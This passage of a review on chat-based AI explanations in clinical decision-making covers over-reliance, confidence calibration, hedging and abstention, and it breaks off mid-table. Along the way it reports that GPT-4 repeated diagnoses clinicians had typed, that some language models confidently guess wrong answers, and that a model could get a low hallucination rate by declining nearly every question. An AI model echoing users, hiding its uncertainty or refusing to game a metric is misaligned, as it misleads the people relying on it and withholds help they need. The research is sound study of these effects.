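Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard that had similar functions. Forty-five healthcare workers and 13 people with machine-learning training answered five questions with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a particular person. The table shows the healthcare workers' results, and its last row combines the first two.

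| | Chat | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Questions they could answer | 86.2% | 74.7% |
| Correct answers, out of those | 91.8% | 66.1% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 79% | 49% |

Answers also took about half as long with chat, a median of 76 seconds compared with 159. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one person. These required them to open the right tab, select the person and rank the features, whereas in the chat they only had to ask. Afterwards, 73% of them thought they would be more likely to use the chat in future.

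All the questions had definite answers that both interfaces could supply, so Slack and colleagues showed that chat is a quick and accurate way to look up facts about a model. The healthcare workers made no decisions about patients, so the experiment does not show whether chat would have improved their decisions.

The comparison by Barbu and colleagues was better controlled in one respect, because the chat and the dashboard used the same prediction model and explanation methods. But only ten people completed the study, online and without supervision, and the researchers excluded five of them for apparent misuse of AI or other dishonest participation. The remaining five were health students and professionals, including a radiotherapist and a final-year medical student.

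All five participants could find a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one input with either interface. The clearest difference came when they had to name the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction, as in the question about patient 42. Four of the five answered correctly with chat, and none did with the dashboard. With the dashboard, all five named the most important feature for patients in general, which appeared in a panel next to the patient's own results. The chat led one participant to think that Gemini, which only interpreted the questions, had made the predictions. A physician who believed this would be judging Gemini's reliability instead of that of the model that made the predictions.

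Participants rated the chat a median of two points higher than the dashboard on a five-point scale for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding of the system, but no higher for trust or for how likely they were to use it again. The three participants interviewed all wanted both interfaces in one tool. One suggested a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another suggested charts inside the chat.

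Five people are enough to discover a problem but not to measure how common it is. If a flaw affects 30% of users, a test with five people has an 83% chance of revealing it. But when one of five people mistakes the chat's language model for the prediction model, the true share of users who would do so could be from under 1% to about 72%. The difference of four correct answers to none could also be due to chance, because a result this one-sided would occur about one time in eight even if the two interfaces worked equally well.

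The participants' wish for a combined tool is a good reason to build and test one. It doesn't contradict the preference for chat that Slack and colleagues found, because their study compared chat with a dashboard and didn't offer both together. Some complaints were unrelated to the interface. For example, a participant who worked in Estonian primary care pointed out that family doctors there don't have access to one of the model's inputs and measure cholesterol in different units.

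Barbu and colleagues also describe an interface by Samimi and colleagues that explains diabetes risk predictions through both charts and chat. It pairs a trained parser like TalkToModel's with a general language model and supports its explanations with scientific evidence. In a study with 30 healthcare professionals, conversation helped them understand the model's assessments, and the evidence helped them decide how much to trust it. The study did not include a dashboard with the same explanations, so the benefit may have come from the explanations rather than the conversation.

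In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a dashboard that includes a language model's written recommendation but no chat. When using it, 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics found their work less demanding and felt more confident in their diagnoses, but those diagnoses were no more accurate.

### Does chat make people rely on the system too much?

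None of these studies measured whether people followed wrong predictions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) did, though with members of the public and a task outside medicine. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Each participant saw ten applications, each listing 11 facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history. They made a first decision alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their decision. The AI was right 70% of the time.

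The researchers divided the participants into five groups of about 61. One group saw only the verdict. The others could also view five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values and counterfactuals, in one of these ways:

- a dashboard
- a chat in which they chose questions by clicking buttons
- the same chat with reminders of the facts behind their first decision, so that they could compare their reasons with the AI's
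- a chat in which they typed questions and GPT-4 ran the explanation methods and wrote up the results

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Button chat | Button chat with reminders | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
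| Correct final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Average time spent | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 45 min | 62 min |

The third row measures over-reliance most directly. When the AI disagreed with a correct answer, people who saw only the verdict kept their answer more than half the time. People who used the dashboard did so about half as often, and people who used the GPT-4 chat almost never did. The gap between the verdict-only and GPT-4 groups is large, at about 1.2 standard deviations. The gap between the dashboard and GPT-4 groups is about half a standard deviation and was also statistically significant.

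Over-reliance did not differ significantly between the button chats and the dashboard, so the chat format alone did no clear extra harm. Over-reliance was significantly higher than with the dashboard only when a language model ran the conversation. This finding is tentative because the GPT-4 chats did not differ significantly from the button chats, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan. Each participant also had at most three chances to reject a wrong prediction, because the AI was wrong about only three of the ten applicants.

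The benefits were small. Only the ordinary button chat made people significantly more likely to accept correct advice than the verdict alone did. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and no group was as accurate as the AI. The reminders, which were meant to make people think harder about their own reasons, had no significant effect on trust or reliance compared with the ordinary button chat.

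The researchers' tests don't support the article abstract's further claim that chat can produce better understanding and higher trust than a dashboard. Participants who used the button chats scored slightly higher on some measures, but none of those differences was significant. On one measure of understanding, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group.

### Was an illusion of understanding to blame?

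He and colleagues suggest that people relied too much on the AI because of an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate one's understanding of how something works. Someone who has asked several questions and received fluent answers may feel that they know how the AI assesses applicants, and may then trust its assessments too much.

The experiment did not measure this illusion. Researchers could do so by asking people to rate their understanding of the AI and then predict its verdicts on new applicants. If people gave high ratings but predicted poorly, the illusion would be real, and researchers could check whether it was strongest in those who over-relied most. He and colleagues offer a correlation as evidence: people who over-relied more also reported greater understanding and trust. But they filled in these questionnaires after the task, so those who had followed the AI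 may have reported high understanding and trust to be consistent with what they had done.

The GPT-4 group does not fit the theory well. It over-relied on the AI most, so according to the theory it should have felt that it understood the AI best. But it tended to rate the AI lower than the other groups with explanations did, including on how understandable and predictable the AI seemed, though the difference could be due to chance.

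The measure on which the GPT-4 group did worse doesn't really test understanding either. Participants named the three facts that had mattered most to their own decisions, and the researchers compared these with the AI's SHAP ranking. A person could understand that the AI relied on credit history and still think income more important. The low score shows that the GPT-4 group often cited different reasons from the AI's. Since the group's final answers matched the AI's 89% of the time, many members seem to have accepted the AI's answers without adopting its reasons.

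Other causes are possible. People in the chat groups had to view at least two explanations for each applicant, and most of the available explanations showed how the AI had reached its verdict, whether or not the verdict was right. The GPT-4 group also spent about an hour on the study, nearly twice as long as the dashboard group, and tired people may simply accept an answer. Lomo, Singh and Ray (2026), in *Interactive XAI in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, propose that interactive explanations can persuade people because the system seems more human. The loan experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, which call for different remedies. For example, shorter conversations might help if the cause is tiredness, but not if it is the system's humanlike manner.

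### When the chat gives the diagnosis

In the larger trials with physicians, the language model they chat with also makes the diagnosis. Over-reliance then means accepting that model's mistakes, so these trials don't show whether a chat would help physicians catch a separate risk calculator's mistakes.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians diagnose written cases with their usual reference sources, and gave some of them GPT-4 as well. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The researchers suggested that physicians lacked experience in prompting it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial on decisions about patients' care, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but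 took longer.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases as the 2024 trial but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to work with a clinician. GPT-4 analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the clinician's, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis, and the clinician could then discuss the case with it. The 70 clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted GPT-4 after giving their own answer and 85% when they saw its analysis first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group with AI. The improvement over the 2024 trial suggests that the design of the conversation matters, but the trials had different participants, so other differences could have contributed.

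The trial also showed that what the user types can influence the AI's answer, a problem that fixed explanations don't have. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case independently even after the clinician had entered an answer. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when GPT-4 had. A physician who types in a suspected diagnosis and gets it back may take this as independent confirmation, even though the AI partly repeated what the physician had typed.

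Everett and colleagues also found that when clinicians answered before consulting GPT-4, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose afterward in 52 cases and fell in 12. In some of those 12 cases, GPT-4 may have talked a clinician out of a correct answer, but the scores alone don't show whether it did.

Physicians can also rely too little on a good chat. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; results from 2026) tested 101 US physicians on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists about real patients. The physicians wrote better plans with a GPT-5.4 chat than with conventional resources. But they often left out valuable recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems working alone. Plans that included those recommendations would have been better than both the physicians' actual plans and the AI's.

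Most of these conversations were very short. When physicians used the AI, they averaged 1.8 exchanges, and those who sent more messages did not do better. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a third of the clinicians who answered first asked GPT-4 nothing beyond the required input. A chat used this way is close to a fixed text, so it may have the same effects.

Asking more questions may not expose the AI's worst errors. Across the systems Wu and colleagues tested, more than 80% of potentially severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. A physician can question a recommendation on the screen, but has to think of a missing test before asking about it.

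### What happens when the advice is wrong on purpose

A chatbot that is usually right gives physicians few mistakes to catch, so some researchers have planted errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as the kind that trained doctors should be able to identify.

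| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These differences are averages over all six cases. If the errors lowered physicians' reasoning scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

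Over-reliance may explain only part of this drop. The comparison group received good advice on the same cases, so physicians who recognised the errors and ignored them would still have lacked the help that the other group had. The trial had no group without AI to show how much of the difference came from being misled and how much from missing good advice. The researchers also prepared the recommendations in advance, so the trial tests how physicians respond to a chat model's text more than whether questioning the model would have exposed the errors.

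*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured over-reliance more directly, though it also used prepared answers instead of a live chat. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer 65% of the time, far more often than members of the public did in the loan experiment. Physicians resisted the wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

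Chanda and colleagues relied on the physicians' own ratings of whether a citation supported the answer. A physician who was already persuaded may have been more likely to rate the citation as supportive, so the citation might not have caused the change of mind. The numbers are also small. Still, many chat products now cite sources, and a wrong answer is harder to dismiss when a citation appears to support it.

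Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Two groups, totalling 72 physicians with AI training, could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained errors in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating from three other language models for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

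The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. It also relied on errors that the researchers had written into ChatGPT's recommendations, and there was no particular reason to expect the other models to make them. If all the models tend to make the same mistake about a rare disease, the traffic light could be green for a wrong recommendation.

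## How can an interface draw attention to a low-confidence prediction?

The traffic light that Qazi and colleagues tested used other language models to evaluate each recommendation. An interface can also use the system's own confidence to flag the predictions that most need checking. The developer has to obtain a confidence value for every prediction, check that these values are calibrated, choose the threshold below which a warning appears, and design the warning. The warning works only if users then correct more of the system's mistakes.

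### Where the confidence value comes from

An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, so the probability of the label it chose can serve as its confidence. A language model's confidence is harder to measure because the model writes free text. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three methods. The developer can read the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

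In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used word probabilities to estimate a model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". Asking a model to state its confidence doesn't require access to these probabilities, but they note that earlier research found it less accurate.

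Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, estimated how unfamiliar a patient is to the model. Their network condenses the patient's data into a few features and predicts from those. A second network tries to rebuild the original data from the same features, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. The formula gives more weight to inputs that matter more to the prediction:

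uncertainty = sum over all inputs of (reconstruction error × share of importance)

An interface can show a prediction's total uncertainty and how much each input contributes to it, so a physician can see which fact about the patient makes the prediction doubtful.

### Checking the calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The developer sorts past predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The error is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

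expected calibration error = sum over bins of (predictions in bin ÷ all predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system makes 1,000 predictions and gets 100 wrong.

| Average confidence | Predictions | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 60% | 0 |
| 85% | 200 | 35 | 82.5% | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 700 | 25 | 96.4% | 2.6 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 2.6, or about 2.3 percentage points. Despite this low figure, the last group contains 25 errors, whereas a confidence of 99% implies 7.

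A low calibration error doesn't guarantee a useful warning. If the system gave all 1,000 predictions a confidence of 90% and 900 were right, its calibration error would be zero, but a physician couldn't tell which ones to check. The developer therefore also needs to measure how often a randomly chosen wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. The method by Wang and colleagues scored about 84% on lung cancer data and 81% on colorectal cancer data.

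### Choosing the threshold

In the same example, the developer could flag only the 100 least confident predictions or extend the warning to the next 200.

| | Flag 100 | Flag 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions flagged | 40 | 75 |
| Right predictions flagged (needless reviews) | 60 | 225 |
| Wrong predictions left unflagged | 60 | 25 |
| Right predictions left unflagged | 840 | 675 |
| Error rate among unflagged predictions | 6.7% | 3.6% |

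The first 100 flags lead to 1.5 needless reviews for every error they catch. The next 200 catch 35 more errors but add 165 needless reviews, or 4.7 per error.

How many predictions to flag depends on how much harm a missed error would do. If a missed error is ten times as bad as having to do a review, and reviewers always spot the error, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%, which favours flagging 300 predictions. If a missed error is only four times as bad, the cut-off is 25% and the developer should flag 100. If it is fifty times as bad, the cut-off is 2% and calibration becomes critical. Going by the system's stated confidence, the last 700 predictions have a 1% chance of error and need no review, but their true error rate is 3.6%, so somebody should review them all. A control room that ranks requests from its vehicles by urgency faces a similar trade-off.

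Some errors escape any practical threshold because the system assigns them as much confidence as its correct predictions. The confidence value usually comes from the same model that made the mistake. If a harmless shadow has features that the model associates with pneumonia, those features produce both the wrong label and the high confidence. Unfamiliar cases are a particular problem because a classifier has to divide 100% probability among the labels it was trained on. Wang and colleagues tested this with retinal scans of diseases that were absent from the training data. A standard measure, based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, gave the unfamiliar scan the higher uncertainty in only 39% of comparisons with familiar ones, below the 50% expected by chance. Their own method did so in 98%.

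Flags can also make people less careful with unflagged predictions. Suppose a physician without flags would catch half of the 100 errors. With 100 flags, the physician catches 80% of the 40 flagged errors, but relaxes and catches only 20% of the other 60. The total is 32 + 12 = 44, six fewer than without flags. In this example, flagging 100 predictions helps only if the physician still catches more than 30% of the unflagged errors. Flagging 300 would raise the total to 65 if both catch rates stayed the same, but a physician who finds nothing wrong in three out of four flagged cases may start to skim them.

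### Ways to express doubt

The same low-confidence finding could appear on a physician's screen in several forms.

| Signal | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | "Pneumonia: 60%" |
| Impersonal hedge | "It is unclear, but this looks like pneumonia." |
| First-person hedge | "I'm not sure, but this looks like pneumonia." |
| Reason for doubt | "The shadow suggests pneumonia, but the patient has no fever or cough." |
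| Refusal | "No finding suggested. Please read this scan without AI." |

No study has shown that a warning in natural language helps physicians or vehicle operators handle low-confidence predictions better. Researchers have mainly tested numbers and graphics with these professionals, and have tested wording only with members of the public.

### Showing clinicians a number

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 US healthcare professionals involved in breast cancer care, about 60% of them radiologists. They classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first without help and then with an AI that was right 81% of the time. Everyone went through the same five rounds of ten images in the same order:

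1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
4. the same, with the suspected tumour's location marked
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked within that location

None of the displays explained the diagnosis in sentences. The researchers counted a prediction as low-confidence if its probability was below 90%. The table shows how responses to low- and high-confidence predictions differed from responses to a diagnosis without a probability.

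| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (5-point scale) | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement with the AI (5-point scale) | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Accuracy, as published | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |
| Time taken | Longer (p = 0.009) | No clear change (p = 0.818) |

Clinicians trusted low-confidence predictions less, agreed with them less and spent longer on them. A warning should have these effects, but the effects don't show that clinicians corrected more mistakes. The confidence display may not have caused the effects either, because the AI probably had low confidence on the images that were hardest to read, and clinicians would have been slower and more doubtful about those anyway.

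The article's abstract also states that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to over-reliance, which reduced accuracy. However, the increase in trust was not statistically significant, and the accuracy figures appear to contain a mistake. The table lists a 1.5-point drop with high confidence as significant and an 8.7-point drop with low confidence as far from significant. If the two p-values were swapped, correcting them would make the margins of error almost equal, as expected. The significant drop would then be the one for low-confidence images, and there would be no evidence of over-reliance on confident predictions. If the two estimates were swapped instead, the drop with high confidence would be 8.7 points rather than 1.5.

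The extra information had little effect on workload. Ratings of mental demand hardly changed from the round that showed only the diagnosis. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the display included the location (p = 0.015), but not significantly in the other rounds with probabilities. Since everyone saw the displays in the same order, practice and tiredness could have affected these ratings.

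The closest evidence on operators comes from aviation. Rezaeian and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots who saw continuous updates of a system's confidence were less likely to follow the system blindly. Those pilots could see confidence change as a situation developed, which a single figure beside a scan does not allow.

Experiments with the public show more clearly that confidence figures affect decisions. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments on loan applications and job candidates, with 242 participants in total. Its statistical model implies that participants who saw a summary of the AI's general rules followed correct predictions about 73% of the time when the AI's confidence was high and 49% when it was low. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, showing feature attributions instead of the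 rule summary made people who do not much enjoy demanding thinking less likely to follow it, but made people who do enjoy such thinking more likely to follow it. That result rests on only 133 decisions (p = 0.041).

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but made no better decisions overall. They struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing that its confidence was low did not help them find the right answer. Physicians may be better able to find it, because they can examine the patient or order another test. They also have to recognise when their own judgement is doubtful. Xu and colleagues found that written explanations brought physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

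Users may disregard even a well-calibrated confidence score. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat each output as either correct or incorrect. In a study by Rechkemmer and Yin, also covered in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the accuracy that people had observed affected their acceptance of predictions more than the stated confidence did.

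### Why a confident tone means little

Most chat products show no confidence value, so users judge an answer's reliability by its wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well this works by having 301 members of the public read language models' answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations raised participants' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

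A model's internal confidence and its readers' confidence can differ in how well they match the model's accuracy, which is called the calibration gap. They can also differ in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, which is called the discrimination gap. A model may have given its answer a probability of only 46%, but that figure does not appear in the text, and a fluent explanation could leave a reader almost certain that the answer is right.

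Like Kayser's X-ray model, a general language model can describe a wrong diagnosis in the same expert prose as a right one. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (Li and Zhu, 2026) found that an old version of ChatGPT explained its choices well but was overconfident in them. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) reports that four language models, like people, tended to overestimate how well they would do at tasks such as trivia.

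Newer models vary widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test listed on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

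For example, suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest. It would give about 24 wrong answers and decline about 16 times, so more than a quarter of its answers would be wrong. The test does not measure tone, but readers get no warning when a guess is worded like an ordinary answer.

### Hedges

A developer can match an explanation's wording to the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues prompted models to write explanations in three lengths, with low, medium or high certainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, users' confidence in the answers came closer to the model's, and users got better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If the model's confidence is badly calibrated, though, the wording will mislead too.

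Phrases that express confidence or doubt are also imprecise. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many such phrases and measured how often people would rely on an answer that began with each one.

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

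People's reliance differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", two phrases that seem interchangeable. All the figures are multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 responses, so smaller differences may be due to chance. A language model that varies its phrases for style could change how much people rely on it even when its confidence stays the same.

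The best-known experiment on hedges found a benefit. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 members of the public eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, and all could look things up. The AI answered half of the questions incorrectly. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's unclear, but it seems...").

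| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct final answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy compared with an AI that didn't hedge. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear", had smaller effects that were not significant. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment doesn't show that first-person hedges work better. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

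The researchers added hedges at random, so hedges were no more likely on wrong answers than on right ones and can't have helped by pointing out the wrong ones. They more likely helped by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported basing their answer on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. People without any AI were about as accurate as those who saw first-person hedges, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm from an unusually poor AI.

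Hedging some answers may make people trust the rest more, but the evidence is weak. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. People who saw first-person hedges showed no such increase, and the researchers did not test the difference.

Hedging doesn't always help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes another study in which hedges lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving their accuracy. A physician who can't quickly check the answer elsewhere might likewise reject more of the AI's advice, whether or not it is right.

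### Explaining the doubt

A sentence that names missing or conflicting evidence gives the physician something to check. Wang and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whom their model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. The overall uncertainty was high (0.916), and just over half of it (0.48) came from the input "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this commented that the physician must know how much the man smokes, not just whether he does. An interface could display, "This prediction is uncertain mainly because the record does not say how much the patient smokes."

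The oncologist supplied the reason in that sentence, because the software had produced only a number for each input. If a language model wrote such sentences, developers would need to test whether they gave the real reason for the uncertainty, for example by adding the missing detail and checking whether the uncertainty falls.

Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. But three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the experts to accept them.

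The experts then saw which parts of the image had contributed to the uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the prediction was right and fall when it was wrong with high uncertainty. When it was wrong with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed. In four responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because, they said, the system's sources of uncertainty matched their own. A system that accurately shows why a case is difficult may therefore seem competent even when its answer is wrong. The study was very small and did not ask the experts for a new diagnosis.

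*Show me the evidence* tested written reasons for doubt most directly, in an experiment with 208 members of the public. For each of eight factual claims, participants saw an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents they could open, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read why the AI was certain or uncertain, including where the documents agreed or conflicted. A second group read reasons for the verdict, and a third got no explanation.

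| | Reasons for uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Used the verdict when certainty was low | 46% | 50% | 44% |
| Participants' documents opened in full | 55% | 57% | 83% |

People in all three groups used the verdict less when certainty was low, so the percentage had an effect. Explaining it in sentences had no detectable further effect, and the type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. A warning meant to make a physician look at the scan again could similarly make that second look less likely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears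 to cover the same experiment, also reports that the explanations did not affect people's confidence in their decisions.

The wording may have been partly to blame. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI correctly judged it false, with 31% certainty. The explanation listed one passage that raised the AI's certainty and two that lowered it. One of the two that lowered it came from a sentence that plainly contradicted the claim. A participant described some of the AI's output as "very contradictory and confused". A shorter sentence about one real conflict might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

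Villavicencio and colleagues varied how finely the uncertainty was broken down. They gave 192 members of the public difficult medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers. One group saw no uncertainty, one saw a single score, one saw a score for each argument for or against the answer, and one saw uncertain words shaded in red. None of the displays significantly changed participants' accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%.

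The shaded words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. People who saw the scored arguments were less confident in their own answers, but they also clicked on a source for fewer questions (32%, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information) and searched the web less. The researchers suggest that people felt able to judge the answer from the display alone. If so, a detailed account of the AI's doubts may be a poor way to prompt a physician to consult the patient's record.

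Disagreement between two sources could be a simpler signal. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants tended to reject wrong advice more often when the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications conflicted. But people who had not seen the separate verdicts showed the same tendency, and showing the conflict did not strengthen it. The cars with conflicting verdicts may simply have looked more doubtful. The researchers also cite work by Reingold and colleagues in which adding each model's feature attributions to a plain notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

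Kim and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues and *Show me the evidence* all gave right and wrong answers similar levels of expressed uncertainty. This separates the effect of the warning from the effect of the error, but it also means people can't use the warning to tell which answers are wrong. The results therefore show how people react to expressed doubt, but not how much a well-calibrated warning would help. A trial with physicians would need to use well-calibrated warnings.

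### Declining to answer

An interface can also withhold low-confidence predictions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends this for models that answer questions about medical images, because physicians have to verify every suggestion and a confident wrong one may bias them. In its example, the interface shows only answers that the model rates at least 6 out of 10 for confidence. The proposal's effect on physicians remains to be tested.

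Withholding low-confidence predictions prevents the physician from copying a doubtful answer, but it also discards useful ones. In the example of 1,000 predictions, withholding the least confident 300 would remove 75 wrong predictions and 225 right ones. The physician would see the other 700 without any sign of doubt, and 25 of those would be wrong. A physician who assumed that the system shows only correct predictions because it withholds doubtful ones would be less likely to notice those 25 errors.

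A system that rarely guesses can still be of little use. On Artificial Analysis's September 2026 list, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. Hospitals comparing products would need to know how many cases each one answers and how often those answers are wrong.

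## Should the system argue for its answer, give both sides, or let the professional judge first?

An interface that withholds a doubtful answer can still show the evidence for and against it. It can instead show nothing until the physician has made a diagnosis. Both designs are meant to stop people from agreeing with an answer just because the system argued for it.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) imagines two friends who help with hard decisions. Bluster always gives an opinion, even when unsure, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you plan to do and gives evidence for and against it, but never an opinion. When Miller described them at a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence. Miller argues that most explainable AI is like Bluster.

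### One patient, three designs

Suppose a 62-year-old woman suddenly becomes short of breath eight days after a knee replacement. She has a fever, a cough and a sore calf, and her X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The AI ranks pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis, but she could also have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill quickly.

| Design | What the physician sees |
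|---|---|
| Recommend and defend | "Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. The patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the X-ray." |
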